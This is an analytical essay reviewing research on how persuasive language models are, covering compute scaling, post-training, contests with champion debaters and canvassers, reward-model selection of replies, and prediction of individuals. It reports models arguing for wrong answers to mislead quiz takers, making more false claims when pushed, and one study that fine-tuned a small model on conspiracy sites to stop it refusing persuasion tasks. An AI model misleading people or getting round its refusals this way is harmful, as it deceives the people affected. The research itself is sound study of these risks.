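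It's safer to treat the gain between the two versions as about equal to the gain from 100 times the compute. The separate estimates for the versions, 11.76 and 8.62, differ by only 3.14 points, and given the uncertainty in the slope, 100 times the compute could add anywhere from about 2.1 to 4.3 points. Even an equal gain is striking, because OpenAI made the change in less than eight months and, as far as outsiders know, without training a larger model. The UK AI Security Institute, which employs several of the researchers, concludes in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that "Post-training matters more than model scale".

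The two explanations of Altman's forecast are that persuasive skill rises with general ability and that developers can train it separately. The results from the models with identical post-training support the first, while those from the two versions of GPT-4o seem to support the second. But OpenAI may have made GPT-4o better at many things between August and March, in which case the newer version was also more intelligent.

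The second explanation has cleaner evidence. A model with 8 billion parameters became at least as persuasive as the August version of GPT-4o when another program, called a reward model, picked the most promising of several possible replies. Nobody would expect this to make it as good as GPT-4o at mathematics. So both explanations are probably partly right.

### The earlier study of single messages

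The same group had found less benefit from scale a year earlier. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 models write 720 short political messages on ten American issues and showed them to 25,982 people. The leading models of the time were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. The larger models' slight advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic.

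This suggests a low skill ceiling for short messages. A very small model may wander off the subject, but a somewhat larger one won't. Once models can write a sensible paragraph in favour of a policy, greater intelligence may not improve it much.

A capable persuader can do more in a conversation than in a single message, because it can answer the other person's objections. In the 2025 experiments, some participants read a 200-word message instead of having a conversation. GPT-4o's message moved them by 6.1 percentage points and GPT-4.5's by 6.9. Conversations moved people about 3 points more with GPT-4o and 3.6 points more with GPT-4.5. Hackenburg and colleagues think scale may therefore matter more in conversation.

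Part of the slope in conversations could still come from the smallest models' incoherence. If so, the line should flatten among larger models. The researchers found that a curve predicted the results no better than a straight line, but 17 models may be too few to show a slight bend.

### Training a small model in stages

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, studied post-training while keeping model size constant. They started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B altered to refuse fewer requests. It still refused to make texts more persuasive, so they trained it on conspiracy websites until it complied. Next they trained it on persuasive arguments. Finally, they showed it pairs of arguments for the same claim and trained it to prefer the one that had changed people's minds more.

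835 Americans then read texts on ten issues, such as whether to keep the penny. Each person read either neutral texts, texts from the model at one of its three stages, or texts by GPT-4. Training on persuasive arguments increased the change in attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations compared with the conspiracy stage. This means that a random reader from the persuasive-argument group would show a larger change than a random reader from the conspiracy group about 58 percent of the time. The last stage added almost nothing, and GPT-4's texts had no more effect than neutral ones.

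This is further evidence that training can change a model's persuasiveness without changing its size. But the comparison is with a model that had just been trained on conspiracy websites, so some of the gain may have come from undoing the damage from that training. GPT-4's failure is also odd, given that GPT-4o's single messages worked well in the 2025 experiments.

The two teams' results also differ on which kind of training works. In the 2025 experiments, training models to imitate successful persuasive conversations had no significant effect, whereas in Dalmiere and colleagues' study, training on persuasive arguments helped. So researchers can't yet say which methods reliably make a model more persuasive.

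### Models that persuade other models

Experiments with thousands of people are slow and expensive, so some researchers have a model try to persuade another model instead of a person. For his master's thesis, *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM*, Roy (2025) gave nine small models invented personalities. One model played the convincer and another the skeptic, and Roy measured how far the skeptic's stated beliefs shifted. He writes that human skeptics would have been ideal, but he lacked the time and resources. He justifies using models by arguing that they learn from human writing, so their beliefs should be roughly like ours.

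A model's response to persuasion is a weak basis for conclusions about people. A model may give way because its developer trained it to be agreeable, or hold firm because its developer trained it to resist pressure, and neither has much to do with how a voter would respond. Roy's measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, also captures only how much two sets of beliefs differ, not the direction of the change. A skeptic who goes from 50 percent confidence in a claim to 70 percent gets the same score as one who goes from 50 to 30, although the second has moved away from the claim.

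Results from newer models show that persuasion depends heavily on the target. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Gemini 3.1 had a strong positive effect on the model Gemma 4 in two setups (0.67 and 0.48 on the researchers' scale) but a negative effect (−0.30) in a third. In that third setup, Claude Opus 4.6 had an effect of exactly zero on both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Mini, with no variation across 80 and 71 trials respectively. Yet Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently the best persuader of people in the 2026 experiments in which AI systems beat champion debaters, so testing it only on those two models would have underestimated its ability to persuade.

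Persuasion between models matters because AI systems increasingly work together, but it isn't a good test of whether more intelligent models have more influence over people.

### Compute is not intelligence

All the slopes relate persuasion to training compute, but the claim is about general ability, which can improve while training compute stays the same. A developer can get a better model from the same compute by choosing better training text. Some models also reason at length before they reply, and that computation doesn't count as training compute. A comparison based on training compute alone could therefore miss a real link between intelligence and persuasion.

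More compute could also make a model more persuasive for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. A model trained on more text has seen more facts about British housing policy and more examples of people arguing about it. It may win more arguments because it knows more about the subject, even if it reasons no better.

Each further gain of 1.59 points in persuasion takes ten times as much compute as the last. This does not necessarily mean that persuasion is nearing a limit, because other abilities of language models also tend to improve slowly as compute multiplies. Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points to a model's score on some general test. Then each 10 points of general ability would go with another 1.59 points of persuasion, and there would be no diminishing returns to intelligence.

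A better study would compare models' persuasive effects with an index of general capability that combines scores on many tests of reasoning, knowledge and programming. Nobody seems to have published one with human participants. The closest evidence comes from Lv and colleagues, who compared test answers with conversations. Their results weigh against the claim, but their questions were about emotions rather than general ability.

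The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues used six models from four companies and found an average effect of about 14 percentage points, compared with 10.6 for the leading models in the 2025 study. If the whole difference came from scale, the 2025 slope would imply about 120 times as much compute. The larger effect hints that more capable models persuade better, but the newer experiments also differed in other ways. Every model was told to use facts and evidence, the most effective strategy in 2025, and the conversations were longer. One of the six models, GPT-4o, was also old.

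The newer models' success may also come more from speed than from insight into people. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human typing speed and message length, the systems did no better than the debaters who had practised against them.

### If the line continues

Taking 10.6 points as the starting level, the 2025 slope gives a simple forecast for a model with k times the compute of that year's leading models:

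persuasive effect = 10.6 + 1.59 × log₁₀ k.

A thousand times the compute would bring the effect to about 15.4 points, and a million times to about 20. Doubling the original effect would take about 4.6 million times the compute, but this figure is very uncertain because the interval around the slope gives a range from about 95,000 to 8 billion. Even at the low end of that range, a somewhat larger model would be only modestly more persuasive.

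The forecast applies only to short typed conversations about policy with paid strangers. A far more intelligent system might choose its targets better or plan a campaign lasting months, and these experiments didn't let the models do either. So influence in general could increase faster with capability, even though persuasion on this task increases slowly.

Even for the same task, later models may not follow the line. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that developers may not be able to keep increasing compute, and that some theories of communication predict a hard limit on how far people can be persuaded. Either could slow progress. However, developers can improve post-training much faster than they can multiply compute by 100. A company's best model could land well above the line if it were trained specifically to persuade, while an equally intelligent model trained to give balanced answers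 could fall below it.

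## Can AI out-persuade the best human persuaders?

In typed conversations with strangers, recent AI systems changed people's minds more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. Most of the AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much information they can produce in a few minutes. Yet as late as 2025, the published comparisons showed no overall difference in persuasiveness between AI systems and people.

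### No difference on average

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven papers that directly compared AI and human persuaders, with 12 comparisons and 17,422 participants. On average, the AI systems were more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval from −0.05 to 0.09. With a difference of that average size, a randomly chosen person who heard from an AI would be more persuaded than a randomly chosen person who heard from a human about 51 percent of the time.

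This average is weak evidence about newer models. The search ended in May 2025, five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven tested a single written message instead of a conversation. The results also varied a lot, and about three quarters of the variation came from real differences between the comparisons rather than chance. When Hölbling and colleagues used model, format and topic together to explain the variation, they found that AI did much better in conversations than in single messages. But they were estimating six numbers from 12 results, and the same analysis implied that GPT-3 models persuade better than GPT-4 models. They warn that the analysis may be fitting noise.

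One of the seven papers, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), reports an early version of a contest in which both sides could earn money. In it, 888 people took a quiz of ten questions with two possible answers each. Some worked alone, and the others had a chat partner, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the partner was secretly told to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers earned money for right answers, and human partners earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they were arguing for.

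| Share of right answers | Alone | Human partner | Claude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partner argues for the right answer | 70% | 78% | 82% |
| Partner argues for the wrong answer | 70% | 62% | 55% |

Claude's misleading arguments reduced the number of questions quiz takers got right by about twice as much as the humans' did. On the first question, people followed Claude's advice about 13 percentage points more often than a human's, but that gap narrowed by about a point with each further question. After people saw through one of Claude's false arguments, they followed its advice 60 percent of the time, down from 73 percent, while seeing through a human's false argument led to no such drop.

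The human persuaders were weak opponents, despite their financial incentive. They were untrained Prolific workers who wrote about 14 words per question, while Claude wrote about 70. A second model, DeepSeek v3, was not significantly more persuasive than they were overall, although it was better at misleading people.

### Champions and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) looked for stronger human opponents in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, later revised and retitled *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Between October 2025 and May 2026 they ran four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. The AI systems were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the first three experiments, the persuader argued for one of ten British policies, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the pension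 age. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was human.

The first human group was 132 ordinary Prolific workers. To find better persuaders, the researchers held a four-round tournament among 1,154 other workers and invited roughly the top tenth, of whom 87 took part.

They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the ten policies themselves, had three weeks' notice, and did about eight hours of paid research. The last group was 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations with the public. The best four in each group except the ordinary workers won prizes of £250 to £1,000.

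| Human persuaders | Their persuasive effect | AI's lead over them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary Prolific workers | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Best tournament players | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |

Each lead has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so chance can't explain any of them. In the first two experiments, AI was also ahead on all ten policies, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was larger among people who initially opposed the policy than among those who already leaned towards it, perhaps partly because someone who starts at 80 out of 100 can rise by only 20 points.

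The tournament players did much better than the ordinary workers, so people do differ in persuasive ability. The players also came within about a point of the debaters, which suggests that years of competitive debating add little on this task.

One person could still be far more persuasive than the group's average. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated each person's effect separately, and the highest estimate was 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI systems. But their method pulls each person's result towards the group's average, because someone with a few good conversations may just have been lucky. Each coached debater had only about 25 conversations. If opinion changes had a standard deviation of 20 points, an average over 25 of them would typically be off by 20 / √25 = 4 points. Without this adjustment towards the average, 3 of 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's. If everyone had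 been as good as the AI, luck alone would have produced about 16. Few of these people can therefore have matched the AI, but the data can't rule out a single exception.

This can fairly be called superhuman persuasion in typed conversations about policy with paid strangers, as far as anyone has tested it. The opponents were among the world's best competitive debaters and canvassers, but debaters learn to convince judges, canvassers mostly talk to people in person, and nobody tested a politician like Bill Clinton.

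In September 2026, the researchers asked participants about the same policies again, about ten months after the first two experiments and five months after the third. The effects of both AI and human persuaders had shrunk substantially.

### Coaching the humans and slowing the AI

Between the first two experiments, 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions studying the AI that had beaten them. They could argue with it, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards, their messages were 19 percent longer, and they made 54 percent more factual claims per conversation. But their persuasive effect rose by only about 1 point, which could be chance (the interval runs from −0.5 to 2.5).

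Limiting the AI's speed and reply length made much more difference. In the first experiment, the debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words on average. The AI systems began replying in under a second and wrote 294 words. In the second experiment, the researchers limited some AI conversations to about 51 words per reply and 92 seconds between messages. In those conversations, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with a difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6).

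Typing therefore seriously handicaps people in these experiments. At a normal speaking pace of 150 words a minute, a debater could say about 240 words in the 95 seconds it takes to type 54, while an AI would need about two minutes to say its 294. So we might expect the gap to shrink in spoken conversation, where a debater's practice would also count for more. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that video messages about politics persuade only slightly better than text, but nobody has to type a reply to a prepared message, so this doesn't show what would happen in a live spoken argument.

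The chat program further handicapped the human persuaders. They couldn't start typing while they waited for a reply, and nobody could paste in text, a rule that kept people from using AI-written answers. A real campaigner could have a page of prepared replies. However, plenty of real persuasion happens in typed messages, where an AI's speed is an advantage.

### Facts, true and false

The AI systems made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims could account for 89 percent of the variation in average persuasive effect. After Hackenburg and colleagues controlled for the number of claims, human and AI persuaders did not differ significantly in their effect. The AI's lead was also a little larger among people who knew less about the issue, as would be expected if they were learning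 from the AI.

The 2025 experiments had already suggested that facts persuade, since the instruction to rely on them worked best. Across the eight strategies, Hackenburg and colleagues found that each extra claim went with about 0.30 points more persuasion. Two techniques from psychology did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as possible: moral reframing, which appeals to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about people's experiences and listens without judging.

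Later facts seem to add less persuasion than earlier ones. At full speed, the 2026 systems made about 25 more factual claims than the slowed ones. At 0.30 points per claim, that would have added 7.5 points, but the actual difference was 4.2.

It's also hard to be sure that the facts are what persuade people. Slowing the AI cut the number of facts, but it also made the replies shorter and slower to arrive, and a long, instant answer may impress people whatever it contains. Participants' ratings give some support to the idea that facts matter. When the researchers slowed the AI, its ratings for strong arguments and for teaching people something fell by about 12 points each, while its rating for making people feel understood fell by 7. The 2025 results also support this idea, because the same models became more persuasive when they made more claims, even though they could write no faster.

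Many of the claims weren't true. The 2025 study found that the training and instructions that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When told to provide information, the newer version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions. A model that has to find 25 facts in favour of one housing policy may run out of true ones. Pressing a model for more claims could increase both its persuasiveness and its errors, so the finding doesn't show that false claims persuade better than true ones.

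In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate. So AI persuasion does not inevitably involve errors on a large scale.

### Social skill or fast recall?

If the AI's lead comes from speed and facts, it arguably has little to do with social skill. On this view, the AI overwhelms people with information faster than any human could type it, and needs no special insight into them. The failure of deep canvassing in 2025 fits this view, because that technique depends most on drawing people out.

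The number of claims the debaters made is further evidence for it. A 54 percent increase of about 1.6 claims means that they went from about 3 claims per conversation to about 4.6. The slowed AI made about 12, yet it only drew with them. We can estimate how far behind the debaters should have been if claims were all that mattered. Going from 37 claims to 12 cost the AI 4.2 points. If each proportional cut in claims costs the same amount, going from 12 to 4.6 should cost

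4.2 × ln(12 / 4.6) / ln(37 / 12) ≈ 3.6 points.

The debaters weren't behind the AI. A rough calculation suggests that they got more persuasion out of each fact, perhaps because they chose better facts or noticed what their partner cared about. The champions may still be better than the AI at this.

The other answer is that using facts well in conversation is itself a social skill. Someone who opposes a higher pension age because her father was a roofer won't change her mind after hearing statistics about government debt. A persuader has to work out why she objects and find a fact that addresses her reason. The 2025 models persuaded people more in conversation than with a prepared message, so they were probably doing some of this. The slowed AI also equalled world-class debaters who had practised against it, which it is unlikely to have done by just listing facts.

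Speed may also be part of social skill rather than an alternative to it. Von Hippel's studies found that people who think quickly seem more charismatic to their friends, and we don't usually consider their charm fake for that reason. If we define social skill by its results, we have to count an AI's speed as part of its skill.

The AI systems needed a fair amount of skill to equal the coached debaters at human speed, and their extra speed then put them ahead. The experiments therefore show that AI can outperform expert humans at a social task without understanding people better than the experts do. They are good evidence that performance at persuasion can rise above the human level, but much weaker evidence that a more intelligent AI has deeper insight into people.

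Researchers could test this by giving debaters an AI that drafts several long replies at once and letting them choose which to send. If the debaters are then more persuasive than the AI working alone, the AI still lacks some human judgement about people.

### Donations to charity

All these results concern opinions, which people can change without giving anything up. In Hackenburg and colleagues' fourth experiment, participants talked with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023.

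In the June version of the paper, the AI raised donations by 17.2 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.4 pence, compared with a chat about something else. The paper described this ratio of about 2.7 as "nearly 3x", and the revised version gives "more than 3x". The change matters little because the ratio is imprecise. The June interval for the canvassers' effect ran from 0 to 12.8 pence, and a ratio becomes enormous when its denominator is close to zero. The AI's lead in pence is more reliable, at 10.8 in the June version, with an interval from 6.4 to 15.1.

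Participants rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven ways of encouraging donations that the researchers asked about, such as stirring emotions or helping people plan to give. The researchers had told the AI to use only one of these, explaining what a donation achieves. This may show that the AI was socially skilled in ways nobody had asked for. But people who liked a conversation may have rated everything about it highly.

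The sums were very small. The firm's real donors had given about £36.50 each on average, and a canvasser who is good at raising that much in person may not be especially good at getting 50 pence out of a survey bonus. When the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect any effect on donations.

### Persuading people against their own interest

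In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interest. These results can partly test that prediction. It doesn't cover all persuasion, only the kind that matters most for fraud, or for an AI trying to get a member of staff to break the rules.

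In the policy experiments, AI competed against trained human persuaders, but participants lost nothing by changing their minds. The donation experiment also used trained persuaders, and giving cost participants money. But many people want to help children and are glad to have given 50 pence, so it would be odd to say that a donor to Save the Children has acted against her own interest the way a fraud victim does.

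The quiz comes closer, because people who believed Claude's arguments for a wrong answer lost money. Quiz takers chose the wrong answer 46 percent of the time when Claude argued for it, compared with 35 percent when a human did, though the human persuaders had no training. The quiz takers didn't mean to act against their interest, since they thought the answer was right. But excluding the quiz for that reason would also exclude most fraud, because people who send money to a swindler usually expect to gain from it.

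None of the experiments tests AI against trained human persuaders when the person being persuaded has something real to lose, so they don't refute the prediction, though they make it less likely. AI beat untrained people at misleading others for money, and it beat trained people when little was at stake. For the prediction to be true, something would have to remove AI's advantage when both conditions hold. That might happen, because a person with a lot to lose may check facts, ask a friend or refuse to continue, and a flood of claims from a stranger could then make them harder to persuade. Even with little at stake, the quiz takers became more wary of Claude after catching it out.

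Researchers could cheaply run a better test by repeating the quiz with champion debaters as the human persuaders and a larger bonus for right answers. Testing whether an AI can talk people out of their savings would be much harder to do ethically.

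## Does a better model of people make a better manipulator?

A fundraiser who could predict a donor's reaction to any letter would not need charm. She could draft a thousand letters and send the one that would work best. An AI system could work in a similar way, by predicting how a person would respond to each of many candidate messages and sending the one with the best predicted result. It could do this without feeling any sympathy for the person. This argument can be written as a formula, which gives some idea of how much a better model of people would add.

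### Picking the best of many messages

The expected gain from choosing the best of n candidates, compared with sending one at random, is

gain = ρ × σ × mₙ.

Here ρ is the correlation between the candidates' predicted and true effects, σ is the standard deviation of their true effects, and mₙ is the expected value of the largest of n random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For 12 draws, mₙ is about 1.63.

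The reasoning is the same as in the earlier estimate of the most powerful person's IQ. If everything follows a bell curve, the candidate with the highest prediction is on average mₙ standard deviations above the average prediction. Its true effect is only ρ times as far above average, because part of its high prediction is luck. Multiplying by σ converts the result into percentage points.

Suppose the fundraiser has 12 letters whose true effects have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and her predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with those effects. If she sends the letter she predicts will do best, her expected gain over choosing at random is 0.5 × 2 × 1.63 ≈ 1.6 percentage points, where 1.63 is the expected maximum of 12 draws from a standard normal distribution. With perfect predictions, the gain would be 3.3 points.

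So better prediction has a limited effect on its own. It raises ρ, which can't exceed 1, and in this example perfect knowledge of the donor only doubles the gain. If all 12 letters were equally effective, σ would be zero and her knowledge wouldn't help her choose between them. She also has to write letters that differ a lot in their effects, which is a separate skill from judging them. A better writer would also raise the average quality of the letters, which the formula leaves out.

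### What a reward model added

Hackenburg and colleagues tried this method in their 2025 experiments on political persuasion. They trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be, given the conversation so far. At each turn, the model talking to the participant wrote at least 12 replies, and the program sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This made two open Llama models 2.32 percentage points more persuasive.

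If we treat the whole conversation as one choice among 12 candidates, ρ × σ must have been 2.32 / 1.63 ≈ 1.42 pp. The formula then predicts the gain from a larger number of candidates:

| Candidates | mₙ | Predicted gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.8 pp |
| 12 | 1.63 | 2.3 pp |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.6 pp |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.6 pp |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 6.9 pp |

It takes more than 80 times as many candidates to double the original gain, so brute search soon becomes a poor way to improve.

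A persuader chooses a reply at every turn of a real conversation, and these conversations lasted seven turns on average. If the gains from separate turns add up, the table still holds, because each turn's gain grows by the same factor. But a persuader could also plan ahead, for example by asking a question now that makes a later argument work better. With 12 possible replies at each of seven turns, there are about 36 million sequences, not counting the other person's possible answers. The formula doesn't include the gain from such planning. It may also overestimate the gain from very large numbers of candidates, since the highest-scoring of a million replies might be an odd one that the reward model scores wrongly because its training data contained nothing similar.

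We can't tell from the gain alone how good the predictions were. If ρ was 0.5, a perfect predictor choosing among 12 replies would have gained 4.6 pp. If ρ was only 0.2, it would have gained 11.6 pp, and understanding people better would increase the gain much more.

With the leading commercial models, the same method added only 0.63 pp on average. It had no detectable effect in one experiment, which used 12 candidates, and added 0.80 pp in another, which used 20. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies are more alike, which means a smaller σ in the formula. That seems plausible, because the reward model was trained on conversations with GPT-4o and should have been able to score such replies. If they're right, predicting people helps less when the replies are already consistently good.

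A developer could make the replies more varied, though. The reward model only compared replies written under the same instructions, so it never compared a story with a list of facts, for example. The researchers therefore think their gain on the open models is probably a lower bound. In a separate analysis, they used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations with the most promising combinations of AI model, strategy, training and personal information. These conversations moved people by 15.9 pp, compared with 9.4 pp for the average condition. Among people who were initially opposed, the effect was 26.5 pp. Much of that gain may come from using the best model and telling it to rely on facts, which takes no insight into the individual.

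The reward model seems to have learned something besides the value of facts. It increased the number of factual claims by 1.15 per conversation. The same researchers compared strategies and estimated a gain of 0.30 pp per claim, so the extra claims would account for about 0.35 pp of the 2.32 pp gain. The rest may have come from better-chosen facts or from replies that better fitted what the person had just said.

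It also lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. Selecting replies for their effect does not in itself favor true ones. But when the researchers told a Llama model to use made-up information, it made more false claims and was no more persuasive.

### How well can models predict people?

The method needs good predictions, and language models are already fairly good at predicting how groups of people respond to messages. The economist Steve Bickley describes a study in *Nature*, led by the psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar, in which GPT-4 forecast the results of 70 American experiments with almost 120,000 participants. Its forecasts correlated strongly with the real effects but were about twice as large. This error would matter to a scientist deciding whether an effect is worth studying, but not much to a manipulator, who only needs to know which message works best.

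Ashokkumar and her colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could identify the social media posts most likely to make people less willing to get a COVID vaccination. Bickley points out that a model that refuses to write such posts might still help someone choose between them.

But GPT-4 was only about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of a group of people, and combining its forecasts with human ones worked better than either alone. Its forecasts therefore didn't reflect an understanding of the public beyond human ability. In Chen, Hu and Lu's *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025), a system built on language models predicted the outcomes of 276 field experiments with 78 percent accuracy. It was less accurate on experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, which a political persuader would often have to deal with.

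Developers can also train models specifically to predict people. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments and trained a 14-billion-parameter model on them. In studies the model hadn't seen, its predictions matched the distribution of people's answers 13 percent better than those of GPT-4o, which has greater general ability.

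Predicting one particular person is harder. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans about their lives for about two hours each. The participants also answered surveys and played games for money. In the revised version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 read each person's interview and some of their survey answers, then predicted that person's answers to other questions.

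| Way of predicting a person's survey answers | Correct |
| --- | --- |
| Always choose the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Claude, given only age, gender, race and similar facts | 60.4% |
| Claude, given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Simulations based only on someone's age, gender and politics were hardly more accurate than treating them as a typical American. Those based on both the interview and surveys closed about two thirds of the gap between the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer and the accuracy with which people repeated their own answers. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) quotes a less useful comparison from the study's first version, in which simulations matched people's answers 85 percent as accurately as the people matched themselves. Always guessing the most common answer would score about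 75 percent by that measure.

A predictor can be more accurate than people are consistent, because both sets of answers contain slips. If each answer had an independent 89 percent chance of reflecting a person's settled opinion, the two sets would agree about 79 percent of the time, but someone who knew the settled opinions would predict 89 percent of the answers correctly. So prediction could still improve, though not by an enormous amount.

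Here too, specific training helped more than using a stronger model. Qwen3.5-27B, an openly available model, got 69.0 percent right without special training when given the same information about each person. After Park and colleagues trained it on other participants' answers, it got 75.2 percent right, more than Claude. The comparison slightly favors Qwen, because its training data included other people's answers to the test questions.

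The games give reason to doubt that these predictions would be useful for manipulation. Participants had to decide, for example, how much money to give away or whether to trust a partner. Even with the interview and surveys, Claude predicted their choices no better than guessing the average for everyone would have. It treated people as more rational and money-minded than they were. Manipulators often exploit people's irrationality, so a model with this flaw would miss some of the best opportunities to manipulate them.

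Predicting what someone thinks also differs from predicting what would change their mind. In the five experiments Park and colleagues included, the simulated people showed roughly the right pattern of effects (r = 0.92), but the effects were typically 4.9 times too large. Five experiments is a small sample, and these were average effects. To tailor a message, a persuader has to know how its effect varies, for example that it works on a retired nurse but backfires on her son. Researchers call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one thing depends on another. *The AI interviewer* cites a study by Cui and colleagues in which GPT-4 repeated 154 psychology experiments and reproduced 76 percent of the main effects but only 47 percent of the interactions. Not all of those interactions were differences between kinds of people, but the result suggests that models are better at predicting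 what usually works than when it works.

Predictions of people's lives are worse still. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams used detailed records of children and their families to predict six later outcomes. According to *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), the best entries were only slightly better than a simple benchmark. The errors depended mostly on which family the teams were predicting and only weakly on the technique, so cleverer methods might not have helped much with the same data.

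The difficulty of predicting people limits some kinds of manipulation more than others. A plot that depends on what someone will do in six years would probably fail, however intelligent the plotter. But a persuader in conversation only has to guess the other person's next response, and can adjust after hearing it.

### Does it help to know who you're talking to?

If tailoring were powerful, an AI with personal information about someone should be much more persuasive than the same AI without it. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had people debate either a human or GPT-4, and gave some of the opponents basic personal facts about the person they were debating. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that people would agree more with their opponent after the debate were 81.2 percent higher than with a human opponent. Odds of 1.812 to 1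 are equivalent to a probability of 64.4 percent, so the same result can be stated as GPT-4 being more persuasive in 64.4 percent of debates where the human and AI opponents weren't equally persuasive.

*AI's new power of persuasion*, an article from EPFL, the Swiss university where the research began, makes clear that the figure compares GPT-4 with human opponents, so it does not measure the benefit of personal information alone. GPT-4 did better than humans even without that information, so some of the advantage came from GPT-4 itself. The estimate is also imprecise, with 900 participants spread over 12 conditions and an interval from 26 to 161 percent.

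The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues give a much better estimate, because they compared the same AI models with and without personal information. They tried three methods:

- They gave the model the participant's initial rating of the policy and a written explanation of it.
- They trained models on conversations that included this material and nine further facts, such as age, party and trust in AI.
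- They gave all of it to the reward model that chose between replies.

Personal information added an average of 0.43 percentage points to the persuasive effect (interval 0.22 to 0.64), about a twentieth of the effect of an average conversation. No method added more than 1 percentage point.

The 0.43 pp measures only the effect of knowing things about a participant in advance, because a model given no personal data could still learn about them from the conversation. If a woman says she opposes a new housing estate because of the traffic, the model can talk about traffic without knowing her age or party. Tailoring as a whole could therefore have a larger effect. It may also be that people respond to arguments in much the same way, so that the best message for one person is close to the best for everyone. Even a perfect model of each individual would then add little, but the experiments don't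 establish this.

Richer information about people might also help a persuader more. People who expect AI to become superhumanly persuasive often point out that there is a great deal about most of us online, and that someone who had read all of it might know our weak points better than we do. The study by Park and colleagues gives this some support, because a long interview greatly improved predictions when basic facts had barely helped. A random fifth of the interview produced most of the improvement. But these were predictions of opinions, and it is unclear how much such an interview would help someone trying to change them.

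### Is persuasion too noisy for great skill?

Some sceptics doubt that better prediction could lead to superhuman persuasion. They argue that few activities have a high skill ceiling, and that those that do are usually formal systems such as chess, with clear rules, an objective measure of success and little luck. Persuasion depends on mood, timing and context, and the people being targeted resist. In the sceptics' view, great politicians were mostly the right people at the right moment, which is why so few of them rose to power repeatedly in different circumstances. They also think salespeople succeed mostly by finding the right customers and making many attempts.

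This is a reasonable warning against treating a famous career as proof of genius, but noise doesn't imply a low ceiling. Poker is so noisy that a good player can lose to a bad one all evening, yet over thousands of hands the better player wins. Noise makes skill hard to see in a single conversation, but it doesn't limit how large the average effect can be. The ceiling is low only if σ is small, meaning that all sensible messages have about the same effect.

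Noise does make persuasion hard to learn. Suppose that people's opinions change during a conversation with a standard deviation of 20 points, and that one opening line is 1 pp more persuasive than another. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, a persuader would have to try each line on about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² / 1² ≈ 6,300

people. A canvasser who had 10,000 conversations in her career, and somehow measured everyone's opinion before and after, would have about a 70 percent chance of detecting the difference, and she would have spent her whole career on one comparison. So human persuaders may bunch together partly because none of them gets enough feedback to become much better than the rest. An AI company could collect that feedback from many conversations at once. Persuasion may therefore have more room above the human level than the sceptics infer from human careers.

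Their point about salespeople also supports the other side of the argument, because finding the right customer takes prediction and search, applied to people instead of messages. A system that could tell who was about to change banks anyway would sell a lot of accounts, even if it talked to customers no better than an average salesperson.

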